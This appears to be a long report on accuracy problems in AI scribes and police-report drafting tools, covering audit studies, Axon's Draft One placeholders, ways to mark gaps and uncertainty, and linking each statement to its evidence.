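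All three products made errors. The share of notes with a verified error was 21.3% for A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these figures, partly because A worked from transcripts while the others worked from audio. A scribe that invents relatively little can still give the signer a misleading note. A produced none of the false examinations, calendar dates, vital signs or advice in the table, but it was the only product with a group of findings, 53 in total, for leaving out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. In one, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the resulting advice but no diagnosis.

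### What other studies found

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported rates that look far lower. They used 25 mock consultations, each written up under 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They labelled 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations, 84 of which could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study comes from a vendor, Tortus AI, which the 2024 preprint lists as its authors' affiliation.

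A sentence rate of 1.47% and a note rate of 31.3% are not in conflict, because a note contains many sentences. These notes averaged about 29 sentences, and each sentence was another chance for an error. If errors fell on sentences at random, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

Real errors probably cluster in the worst notes, which would lower that share. The calculation shows why a buyer can't compare one vendor's sentence rate with another's note rate. It doesn't show that the two studies agree, because Asgari and colleagues pooled good and bad set-ups, their doctors applied a different standard, and Fox and colleagues counted omissions as well as false content.

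The omission rate uses yet another denominator, the number of transcript sentences. Asgari and colleagues' doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, as relevant content missing from the note. That is almost four omitted sentences per note, compared with fewer than one hallucinated sentence for every two notes, even though the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate.

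*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2024 pilot in real clinics at the University of California, Davis, a health system that was using an AI scribe, not selling one. Thirty-one volunteer physicians rated 356 of their own AI drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft wrongly included or misattributed something that people had discussed. Fox and colleagues found a similar rate of omissions, 15.4% of notes, although the two teams looked for them in very different ways.

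The physicians judged that 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Because the physicians relied on their own knowledge of the visit rather than a transcript, the survey could miss any error they found plausible.

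They also rated errors by potential harm, which is different from whether the signer could honestly vouch for the text. One draft included advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given, and this error received a severity score of 0, the lowest on the scale. The entry may well have been harmless to the patient, but the clinician who signed it would still be claiming to have given the advice.

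In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), Suki, another scribe vendor, compared its product's notes with notes written by physicians. Specialist reviewers read both notes for each of 97 real visits without knowing which was the software's. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians had not been at the visits and wrote from the recordings, so the 20% does not describe the notes that doctors write about their own patients, but it does show that human reference notes contain errors too.

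The match between this 31% and the rate in the three-product audit is a coincidence. Palm and colleagues' reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies came from invented content. Fox and colleagues included many other kinds of failure, such as omissions, and counted each one only after an attempt to refute it had failed.

Surveys of users produce higher numbers still, because they count people who have ever seen an error. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 clinicians who had tried a scribe at an Australian hospital service, and 47% had seen it hallucinate. The hallucinations included weights, blood pressures and drug allergies that nobody had discussed. Yet when a senior clinician on the project scored 18 of the scribe's notes for freedom from hallucination, they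 averaged 4.83 out of 5. Both results can be right, because an error that appears in few notes will still reach many of the people who use the tool for months.

In all of these studies, invented content and omissions were common enough that most regular users will encounter them. Both vendor studies found these errors in the vendor's own product, where a company has the least reason to look for them. The studies don't provide a single error rate that a hospital could plan around.

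### Police footage

There is less evidence on police reports. Mustafa and Husain (2026) point out in *From Weapons to Events* that researchers have judged AI tools for body-camera footage by how much officers use them and how much time they save. Nobody had checked whether each reported event appears in the recording.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports without using the video. In findings reprinted by Techdirt, the group asks whether a sentence such as "the subject made a threatening gesture" would come from the officer or from the software's guess based on the sound. It also asks whether the report could present a suspect who says "yeah" to show that they are listening as having agreed or confessed. These are possible errors, not documented ones, but the clinical audits found the same kinds of changes.

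Mustafa and Husain tested systems that do use the video. They assembled UKBWV-27, a set of 27 publicly released recordings from UK police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and produce a transcript that labelled each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. An LLM judge checked every listed event against the video and audio. In a sample of 100 events, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96.

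The judge found 13.6% of events unsupported by the recording for the best system, which Mustafa and Husain built themselves, and 29.5% for the worst. The best system also failed to attribute 27.7% of utterances to the right kind of speaker, including some utterances it missed altogether. Its word error rate was only 5.7%, about what O'Kane and colleagues report for professional human transcribers. A transcript can therefore get nearly every word right and still attribute a bystander's threat to the suspect.

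These rates don't estimate how often police reports are wrong, because Mustafa and Husain chose the recordings as a stress test, and most came from news outlets, which favour severe and high-profile incidents. Police have never used the best system, and it produces lists of events, not finished reports. The results suggest that errors will concentrate in noisy recordings, since every system did worst on the three dominated by shouting or crowd noise. Arrests and fights are often that noisy, and reports on them are likely to matter.

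Police in Heber City, Utah, said an AI-written report turned an officer into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Anyone who reads that draft will delete the frog, but they could miss an invented threat or a misattributed remark because it would fit the rest of the report.

Meijer and de Jong saw both kinds of error in their clinic. Their scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as the Dutch for "plant care", which is obviously wrong. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history. No cardiologist had given that advice, but it would be normal in a cancer patient's notes.

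### What the failures have in common

None of these studies looked inside a commercial product to see what caused a particular error, so the causes are inferred from the output. It is fairly clear that mishearing isn't the whole explanation, because product A in the audit worked from transcripts and still recorded planned tests as done and gave patients a sex that nobody had stated. Better speech recognition would help with the plant care error but not with these.

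A more important cause is that people in a conversation ask questions, make offers, change their minds and trail off, while a clinical note or police report consists almost entirely of statements. To turn the conversation into a document, the model has to infer whether each speaker was asking, offering or asserting something, and it often gets this wrong even when it keeps the subject right. For example, it records a question about earlier advice as advice, or a choice between two drugs as two prescriptions.

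Corrections can disappear in the same way. One clinician in the audit proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any category from earlier studies of scribes. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so it was not invented. Two of the three products made the error, but only one consultation was involved, so nobody knows how common it is.

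Shortening the text makes this worse. The words that show a statement's source or certainty are mostly small ones, such as "about", "at home", "if" and "she said", and a summary can drop them and still seem complete. In the audit, a patient recalled a blood sugar result of about 7.7%, and the note gave it as a definite 7.0%. In the California pilot, an instruction to continue a medicine only under certain conditions became "take for one month".

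Extra processing steps can remove even more context. Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of short facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. Across the same number of consultations, the notes had 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, up from 4 and 24 in an earlier set-up that wrote the note directly. They tested this only once, and the prompts differed in other ways, but the result fits Sarkar and colleagues' warning about splitting text into pieces that lose their context. Once "Have you had an ECG?" has become the item "ECG", the model that writes the note receives no indication that it was a question.

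The model tends to fill gaps in the source record with typical details, which are hard to spot as additions. Memon and colleagues report that their scribe tended towards particular diagnoses and the features that usually go with them. One doctor complained that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". A specific detail in a report written by a person usually reflects something somebody noticed, but a generated draft may include one only because most documents of that kind do.

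An early guess can also shape the rest of a draft. If the assistant guesses that a patient is a woman, later sentences will call the patient "she." In the audit, invented names and sexes often appeared throughout the note. A reader who checks the draft for consistency won't catch the guess, because every later mention repeats it.

Readers may prefer drafts like these. Palm and colleagues' reviewers marked more hallucinations in the AI notes but also rated them more thorough, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%. A fuller note looks as if its writer paid closer attention. An accurate draft of a note on a telephone consultation would have an empty examination section, and would look unfinished next to a competing product's draft with that section filled in.

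## Writing gaps, inferences and uncertainty into the draft

An empty examination section is accurate after a telephone call but ambiguous, because the next doctor can't tell whether nobody examined the patient or somebody did so silently and the microphone missed it. Writing "Not examined (telephone)" removes the ambiguity. Most fixes to a draft are about that short, but it is hard to choose the right one.

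### Five ways to handle missing information

When the source record lacks a detail or leaves it unclear, a drafting assistant has five options. It can mark the gap where the detail belongs, or ask the signer. It can write only what the record supports, with an attribution or a hedge. It can suggest an inference outside the document, such as in a side panel, for the signer to adopt or reject. It can also leave the detail out.

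The choice depends on where the statement would come from, what could happen if it were wrong or missing, and whether the signer can supply the answer.

| Situation | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains the statement | Write it with its source and any hedge | "The patient says it came up yesterday" |
| It follows by simple arithmetic | Write it and show the basis | "Yesterday (2 November)" |
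| The document needs it and the signer can supply it | Ask, or leave a gap marker, and block signing until the signer responds | The dose of a drug; an inaudible answer about allergies |
| The document needs it and the signer can't supply it | State that it is unknown or awaited | "Blood result awaited" |
| It is a conclusion for the signer to draw | Offer it outside the document, or ask an open question | A diagnosis; grounds for an arrest |
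| Nothing turns on it | Leave it out | The condition of a driving licence |

A document needs a detail if the law or the form requires it, or if its absence could change what the next reader does. Allergies, doses, the reason for a traffic stop and any use of force clearly qualify.

Conclusions are harder, because a suggestion can influence the person judging it. A doctor who sees "shingles?" beside a note can compare it with the view they already formed, but an officer who sees "driver impaired?" might adopt the phrase and then look for reasons to support it. When someone's liberty depends on the conclusion, it is safer for the assistant to ask what the officer concluded and why, without suggesting an answer.

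### Draft One's placeholders

Draft One relies heavily on gap markers. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software writes a bracketed [INSERT] statement where the audio did not provide "the necessary information". The guide doesn't define "necessary". Clicking inside the brackets selects the whole placeholder so the officer can type over it. The software shows an error message if anyone tries to submit a report that still contains a placeholder.

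A sample draft appears at the front of Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, a study of the product. It describes a driver stopped for speeding in a school zone and has seven placeholders in about 250 words. They ask for:

- the method of determining the speed
- the condition of the licence, "or any anomalies"
- any checks on the licence
- the reason for giving a warning instead of a ticket
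- any final safety advice
- any further actions after the warning
- a conclusion, with anything that happened after the footage ended

The method of measuring the speed matters a great deal because it is the basis for the stop, while the condition of the licence is almost certainly irrelevant. The draft doesn't give the car's speed or include a placeholder for it, though it has placeholders for other details.

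A draft with placeholders can still contain unmarked inferences in the sentences between them. In the sample, the officer addresses the driver "by the name on the license, Mike". A recording can show that the officer called him Mike, but not which name was on the license unless somebody read it aloud.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that officers can quickly delete the placeholders instead of filling them in. Axon's descriptions of the requirement vary. One Axon page says that officers must fill in the blanks and provide key information before they can copy or submit a report. Axon's *Draft One vs other generative AI solutions for police report writing* says they must have "reviewed and updated" every section that needs more information. But in Police Magazine's account of the safeguards, an officer can meet the requirement by either adding information or removing the placeholder.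 The user guide is consistent with that account, because the error message depends on whether a placeholder is still there, and the guide describes no check on what replaced it.

An optional setting slightly discourages officers from deleting placeholders. A police department can require officers to change a minimum share of a draft's words, set between 10% and 40%, before submitting it. Replacing a placeholder with new text counts towards the minimum, but deleting one doesn't. Deleting or moving other words also counts, so an officer with a 300-word draft and a 10% minimum could delete every placeholder, cut a 30-word sentence and meet the requirement. Departments can also choose to display a warning when a draft falls short and let the officer submit it anyway.

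EFF is right about how deletion works, but deleting a placeholder is sometimes correct. An officer with nothing to add about a licence should delete the placeholder asking for anomalies. However, the finished text looks the same whether the officer had nothing to add, forgot, or never read the placeholder. If an officer deletes the placeholder about measuring speed, the narrative goes straight from the speed limit to the driver's reply, and a prosecutor can't tell that anything is missing. EFF also reports that, on at least three occasions, a software bug let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

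Part of the weakness is that the placeholders serve two purposes. Noah Spitzer-Williams, the product manager, said in OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024) that they prompt officers to add information and also act as a proofreading check. In Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024), he said that Axon wanted "enough friction points" to make officers take each step seriously. These purposes conflict, because a proofreading check works best with placeholders throughout the draft, while a gap marker is informative only where something important is missing. Officers who have just deleted several trivial placeholders are more likely to delete the next one without thinking.

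Andrew Ferguson compares the process to a "Mad Libs" of suspicion, after the party game in which players fill in the blanks in someone else's story. The comparison identifies a real risk, because the blanks direct officers' attention to the details the software marked as missing. It is a little unfair to officers, though, since they can rewrite the whole draft.

A better design would let the officer clear a marker only by typing an answer or choosing a reply such as "not observed", "did not check", "don't remember" or "not relevant". "I saw no weapon", "I did not search him" and "he had no weapon" are different claims, and an officer may be able to vouch for only one of them. If the detail is important, the assistant would turn the reply into a sentence in the report. Otherwise, it would remove the marker and keep the reply in the stored record.

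People may type anything to get past a compulsory field, so entering "Don't remember" has to take no more effort than making up an answer. The case for this design, like the case for the present placeholders, rests on reasoning rather than trials. In Axon's study, 24 experts rated 59 reports written with Draft One and 59 written by officers alone. They scored the Draft One reports higher for terminology and coherence and found no clear difference in completeness, neutrality or objectivity. None of these five scales measured accuracy, and the study didn't compare drafts with and without placeholders.

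### Asking the signer

Draft One can also ask for information before drafting. After the officer selects a recording, the software analyses the transcript and lists details the officer might add, with a text box for each and a larger box for typed or dictated notes. The officer can ignore any suggestion or skip the step. Some other products interview the officer aloud, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

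Asking the signer first can stop a wrong guess from spreading through the draft. It also lets the signer answer before reading a fluent account of events that might influence their memory.

The signer's answers are new evidence, however, so the assistant should keep them as a separate, dated part of the source record. What an officer types after an incident is different evidence from what the camera recorded during it. Axon tells officers not to worry about how they phrase their notes, because Draft One will "polish" them and work them into the narrative. The system doesn't store the notes, although its audit trail shows that the officer supplied some. If "going maybe 40ish" in the notes becomes "travelling at 40 mph" in the draft, nobody can later compare the two.

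A question should also not suggest its own answer, as "Did you smell alcohol?" does. Asking "What, if anything, did you notice about the driver?" avoids this and lets the officer mention something the software would not have asked about.

### Wording

"Said" is the safest attribution verb, because "admitted", "claimed" and "refused" all add a judgement about the speaker. In Axon's sample, the driver "acknowledged the infraction" and "expressed unawareness of the speed limit". Both phrases might summarise "Sorry, I didn't know it was 25", but "acknowledged the infraction" reads like a confession. The driver's own words would be shorter and more useful.

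Clinical notes often include phrases like "denies chest pain", which mean that somebody asked and the patient said no. If nobody asked, the assistant should leave the symptom out or, if the symptom matters, write "not asked".

Attribution also has to cover every statement that came from the source. In "The shopkeeper said the man had a knife. He threatened her with it," the second sentence reads as the officer's own observation. Starting it with "She said" fixes this. In a clinical note, a heading such as "History from patient" can attribute a whole paragraph, as long as everything under it came from the patient.

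The assistant should keep the speaker's hedges and add none of its own. If a witness said "about six feet, I think", the draft should include both "about" and "I think", in quotation marks if the exact words could matter. If an officer said "the car was blue", the assistant should not change this to "the car appeared to be blue", because a defence lawyer will ask about a doubt the officer never had.

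Relative times should appear as the speaker gave them, followed by any calculated date. In their audit, Fox and colleagues found that "last December" had become December 2025, which conflicted with the patient's stated age. If the note had kept "last December", a reader could have spotted the mistake. A scribe that knows the date of the visit can safely write "yesterday (2 November)".

The verb used for an action should show how far the action had progressed. A clinician can discuss, offer, order or carry out a test, and a draft should use the verb the recording supports. A draft should also keep any condition or urgency attached to an instruction. One clinician in the audit told a patient to get in touch urgently if they suddenly gained weight, but the note attached the weight gain to a routine booking instruction.

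### Directive 203

US intelligence analysts also have to separate what they know from what they conclude. The National Intelligence University traces their current rules partly to a flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive put the requirement into practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replaced that directive in 2015 with Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*.

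The directive requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions, which are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and their judgements, which are conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state any assumption that fills an important gap and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under that rule, the smoking history described earlier would read "15 pack-years, assuming a pack a day", and the next doctor would know what to ask. A scribe can do better still by asking the doctor about the missing detail before they sign.

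Directive 203 also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It bars stating an event's likelihood and the level of confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break the rule. A police report can use the same separation: "I think he broke the window. I did not see it happen, but his hand was bleeding and he had glass in his sleeve."

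The rules are a good model partly because they require analysts to give every judgement that would be useful to the reader, including difficult ones that may turn out wrong. Agencies also train analysts in the rules every year and regularly review their work against them.

The standards have shaped human writing for almost two decades, but that doesn't prove they made it more accurate. They also exclude purely law enforcement information. An analyst states their own judgement, while a drafting assistant writes in somebody else's name. An assistant can follow the standards in separating facts from inferences and stating assumptions openly, but the signer has to supply the judgements.

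The probability scale transfers less well to clinical notes and police reports, because most of their readers have never seen it. Unless the document defines its terms, the assistant should keep the speaker's own word or number. For example, it shouldn't change a doctor's "probably" to "70%", or the reverse.

### Can a model's own hedges help?

Recent research suggests that hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" carry too little information to mark a model's doubtful sentences.

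Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the probabilities that models computed internally for each answer were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of their answers over repeated attempts, the hedges in their wording, and finally the percentages they stated outright. Printing "85% confident" beside a sentence would therefore probably be less reliable than a hedge, even though it would look more rigorous.

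Readers also interpret the same hedged phrase differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer conveyed, and got usable responses from seven to ten readers per language. For English phrases, readers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide. Some readers' ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower values than readers of the other six languages did, so translation may change how certain a witness sounds.

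Developers can have a model express uncertainty by matching its confidence to the likelihood that people, on average, take each phrase to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". This is a sensible way to choose words, but a particular judge may read "probably" differently from the average.

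A model might still use hedges consistently, even if it doesn't use them as people do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, then sampled further answers to each question and checked how often these contradicted the original. They took few contradictions to mean high confidence, and calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge.

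The meanings of hedges shifted between tasks. When the confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges on one set of questions was used to predict the model's confidence on new questions from the same set, the average error was 11 percentage points. On a different set, the error was 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all had similar meanings, so they had less room to shift.

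Most models appeared to rank their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 would mean an identical order. A hedge from a model like this is some sign of doubt, but "possibly" and "probably" may not indicate different amounts of doubt.

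Models may also hedge less in situations where hedging matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research on risk communication that found models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Both conditions are common in clinics and at crime scenes.

These experiments used questions with answers, so the exact figures won't carry over to drafting from a transcript. A more basic objection is that a model's hedge in a signed document can misreport what the signer knows. In "The car was probably blue", the reader takes "probably" to be the officer's doubt about the colour, even if it is really the model's doubt about the transcript. The assistant should instead raise the model's doubts as questions to the signer.

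A model's internal probabilities might help the assistant decide which questions to ask, but they can't replace checking the draft against the source record, because the model may assign a high probability to an examination finding it invented.

### The cost of too many markers

Every marker takes time to deal with, which reduces the time these products are meant to save. Spitzer-Williams says Draft One gets an officer 70–80% of the way to a complete report. If most of the remaining work is deleting requests for unnecessary details, officers will start to skim the requests.

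Too many hedges also do harm. If every sentence in a note begins "it appears that", the reader can't tell which finding was actually uncertain and which ones the signer was sure of. Directive 203's duty to make difficult judgements applies here too, because a note that never commits to a diagnosis may be useless to the next doctor even if it protects the writer.

The best way to limit the number of questions is to rank gaps by consequence. An assistant can ask about the few that could change treatment, an arrest or a verdict, combine related questions, and silently leave out details that don't matter. It shouldn't leave out anything consequential just to ask fewer questions. Buyers should measure with their own staff how many questions a busy signer will answer properly.

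### The telephone note, rewritten

Following the rules above, the scribe's note on the invented telephone consultation about a rash would look like this:

> Telephone consultation, 3 November 2026. Patient says a rash came up yesterday (2 November). He describes a band of little blisters on the left side of his chest, which burns. He reports a reading of 37.9°C on his own thermometer this morning. He sounded a bit hoarse. Not examined. Assessment: [your diagnosis or impression]. Aciclovir prescribed, [dose and duration, from the prescription]. Asked him to book a blood test with reception.

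The GP would see a suggestion beside the note: "The symptoms and prescription are consistent with shingles. You did not name a diagnosis during the call. Do you want to add this diagnosis or write your own?"

| Original wording | What changed and why |
|---|---|
| "Onset 2 November 2026" | "Yesterday" is back, with the calculated date beside it, so a reader can check the arithmetic |
| "Temperature 37.9°C" | The note now shows that the patient took the reading at home |
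| "On examination, band of small blisters" | The description stays, but as the patient's. "Not examined" replaces the false examination |
| (no mention of burning) | The patient said the rash burned, and the first draft omitted it |
| "Voice hoarse" | "A bit" is back, and "sounded" shows that the GP heard it |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | Nothing in the recording supports it and little turns on it here, so it goes without a marker |
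| "Diagnosis: shingles" | The inference moves outside the note until the GP adopts it |
| "800 mg five times daily for seven days" | A marker replaces the guess, because a wrong dose could harm him and the GP can look it up |
| "Blood test done today" | The note now records the request the GP made |

The new draft has two markers and one suggestion. The GP might fill in the assessment as "Probable shingles, from patient's description", which states her opinion and its basis. If the scribe has access to the prescribing system, it can copy the dose from there instead of asking her.

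### A traffic stop, rewritten

This invented stop leaves more for the signer to supply. The camera's clock reads 23:20 when an officer says over the radio that a silver Ford has just drifted over the centre line. The driver tells him she had "maybe two beers" at her sister's "an hour ago or so". He asks whether she has taken any medication, and a passing lorry drowns out her answer. He says he would like her to do a walking test. "My knee's bad," she replies, "is that a problem?" He radios for a colleague to bring a breath-test device, and the recording ends. Nobody has mentioned a smell, her eyes or her fitness to drive. A careless assistant writes:

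> At 23:20 I saw a silver Ford cross the centre line repeatedly. The driver admitted drinking two beers at a party at 22:20. I smelled alcohol and saw that her eyes were bloodshot. She denied taking medication. She refused a walking test, citing a knee injury. I determined that she was impaired, and a breath test was given.

A better draft would be:

> At 23:20, by the camera's clock, I saw a silver Ford drift over the centre line. The driver said she had had "maybe two beers" at her sister's "an hour ago or so". [What, if anything, did you notice about her?] I asked whether she had taken any medication. [Her answer is inaudible. What did she say?] I said I would like her to do a walking test. She said her knee was bad and asked if that was a problem. [What happened about the test?] I asked a colleague to bring a breath-test device. [Did anyone give her a breath test? If so, who, when, and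 with what result?]

The draft drops "repeatedly" because the officer described one drift. It changes "admitted" to "said" and restores her "maybe" and the detail that the party was her sister's. It also keeps "an hour ago or so" instead of 22:20, a precise time she never gave. An expert might later use that time to estimate how much alcohol was in her blood while she was driving.

The assistant had filled in the smell and the bloodshot eyes. An open question replaces them, so that the officer can report what he noticed without a list of typical signs to agree with. The denial about medication was based on an inaudible answer. The draft recorded a refusal when she had asked a question about her knee, and in some places refusing a test has its own legal consequences. "A breath test was administered" turned a request for a device into a completed test, and the passive verb obscured that nobody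 knew who had given it.

The officer's conclusion gets an open question outside the draft: "Did you reach a view on whether she was fit to drive? If so, when, and why?" Once he has answered everything, the signed version might read:

> At 23:20, by the camera's clock, I saw a silver Ford drift over the centre line. The driver said she had had "maybe two beers" at her sister's "an hour ago or so". Her breath smelled of alcohol. I asked whether she had taken any medication. I do not remember her answer, and it is inaudible on the recording. I said I would like her to do a walking test but did not go ahead because she said her knee was bad. At 23:40 Officer Lee gave her a breath test, and I saw the device show 0.09. I then concluded that she was not fit to drive.

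Four questions in so short a report is a lot, but each concerns something that a court would probably ask about.

### What stays in the signed text

The signed version of the traffic report has no brackets, but a reader can still see where everything came from. It keeps the attributions, the speakers' own hedges, the basis for any calculated time, and plain statements such as "not examined", "inaudible" and "I do not remember". The signer vouches for these details too, and the Ministry of Justice's rules on affidavits require some of them.

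Gap markers, unanswered questions, software suggestions and confidence labels should all be removed before anyone signs, and contradictions between the draft and the record should be resolved. If the recording is wrong or incomplete, the signer should say so in the text. If information won't arrive in time, the marker should become an ordinary sentence that the signer can vouch for when signing, such as "I have not yet received the laboratory result".

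An adopted suggestion needs no permanent "AI-suggested" label in the prose, because the signer is now giving it as their own opinion. Its origin can go in the stored record, along with any evidence links. But clicking "accept" isn't enough to make a suggestion the signer's own opinion. Bond Solon's *New Statement of Truth* sets out the declaration that expert witnesses in English civil cases have signed since October 2020. In it, they confirm that the opinions in their report are their "true and complete professional opinions". An expert who accepted a suggestion without thinking it through could not honestly sign that declaration.

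## Linking each statement to its evidence

In the rewritten telephone note, "Patient says a rash came up yesterday" gives the source of the statement, but anyone who doubts it still has to search the recording for his words. With provenance markup, the software stores labels and evidence links alongside the text, so the GP can select a line and read or hear the passage behind it.

### From a sentence to a link

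An assistant can produce the markup in seven steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
2. Search the source record for passages that might support each claim.
3. Test whether those passages do support it.
4. Assign a source class, such as reported or inferred.
5. Store the claim, its class and its links together.
6. Show the links to the signer.
7. Repeat the search and the test whenever someone edits the claim.

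In the scribe's first version of the note, for example, one sentence contained both the false examination and the patient's description of his blisters, and each needs its own record. Splitting a sentence can also produce a claim that the note doesn't support. The scoring method in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by dropping any extracted claim that does not follow from the note it came from. A drafting assistant can run the same test, but it should split the sentence again instead of dropping the claim, because the GP will sign the whole sentence.

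To find candidate passages, software can look for shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The search also has to return some of the surrounding conversation, because a patient's "no" supports "no known allergies" only together with the question, and a later remark can cancel an earlier one. In the splint case that Fox and colleagues found, a link to only the first mention of a thumb spica would look like good evidence, even though the clinician took it back in the next few words.

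A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage also has to accept the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for making AI text cite its evidence, describes several automatic tests of support. Some use a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, some use an LLM judge, and some count shared words. Counting shared words is a poor test because "he took the breath test" and "he never took the breath test" contradict each other but share nearly all their words.

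Any change to a statement's wording, or any correction to the transcript, should cancel the support verdict and the signer's confirmation until the software has tested the claim again. Otherwise, if the GP changes 37.9°C to 38.9°C, the old link still opens the passage where the patient said 37.9 and appears to support the new figure.

### Linking while writing or afterwards

An assistant can link each claim to its evidence while writing the draft or add the links afterwards. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on questions that came with source documents. In its framework, FullCite, a model follows every claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation from that document.

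They tried three versions. The simplest relied on instructions alone. Another allowed the model to produce only text from the document while it was quoting. The third let the model quote freely, then replaced an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document if the two were similar enough. They also tested generate-then-retrieve, in which the model answers first and a search tool then looks for sentences in the documents that match the answer.

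The table gives scores out of 100 for the model Gemma-3-12B on general-knowledge questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from experts in 32 fields (ExpertQA). "Passage" measures how much the cited text overlapped with the passages that annotators marked as evidence. "Similarity" measures how close the cited text was in meaning to the model's claim.

| Method | Passage: ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA | Similarity: ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
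|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Restricted quoting | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 | 72.2 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| Quoting, then repair | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Answer first, search afterwards | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.9 | 57.3 | 42.4 |

Searching afterwards was by far the best way to find the marked passages on ASQA, and narrowly the best on ExpertQA. But on all three sets of questions, the text it attached was the least similar to what the model had written. This suggests that a search can find good evidence for the right answer and attach it to a claim that says something else. It doesn't show that the links were wrong, because text can support a claim without closely resembling it.

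The danger is greater in a clinical note, where the passage can match the claim almost perfectly. Suppose no examination took place, but a scribe writes "On examination, band of small blisters on left chest" because such notes usually contain one. A search tool looking for the nearest passage then finds the patient describing a band of little blisters on the left side of his chest. The link works and the words match, so the examination appears to have evidence behind it.

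Writing the links along with the text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In FullCite the claim comes first, so the model can write a stock sentence and then pick a quotation to fit it. Restricted quoting guarantees only that the quotation exists, so it may not support the claim. Choosing the passage first is safer. Hossain and colleagues do this when they add missing material to a finished note. Their software gives the model the name of a missing concept and up to two turns of the conversation that mention it, and tells it to add a sentence if the quoted words support one. The model could still state something more firmly than the passage does, so the new sentence needs testing like any other.

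Whichever method an assistant uses, it should leave a claim unlinked and flag it when no passage passes the test. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a tool that links every sentence of a summary to the most similar sentence in the source note, however weak the match. It labels the match "verified" if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70. The team chose that threshold by having clinicians review matches, and says that nobody has formally validated it. "Similar passage found" would be a more accurate label, because two sentences on the same subject can score highly even if one contradicts the other.

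### How often the links are right

Citation precision measures how many of the links are good, and citation recall measures how many of the claims have enough support. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, defines them in roughly this way:

citation precision = links that help to support their claim ÷ all links

citation recall = claims that their links fully support ÷ all claims

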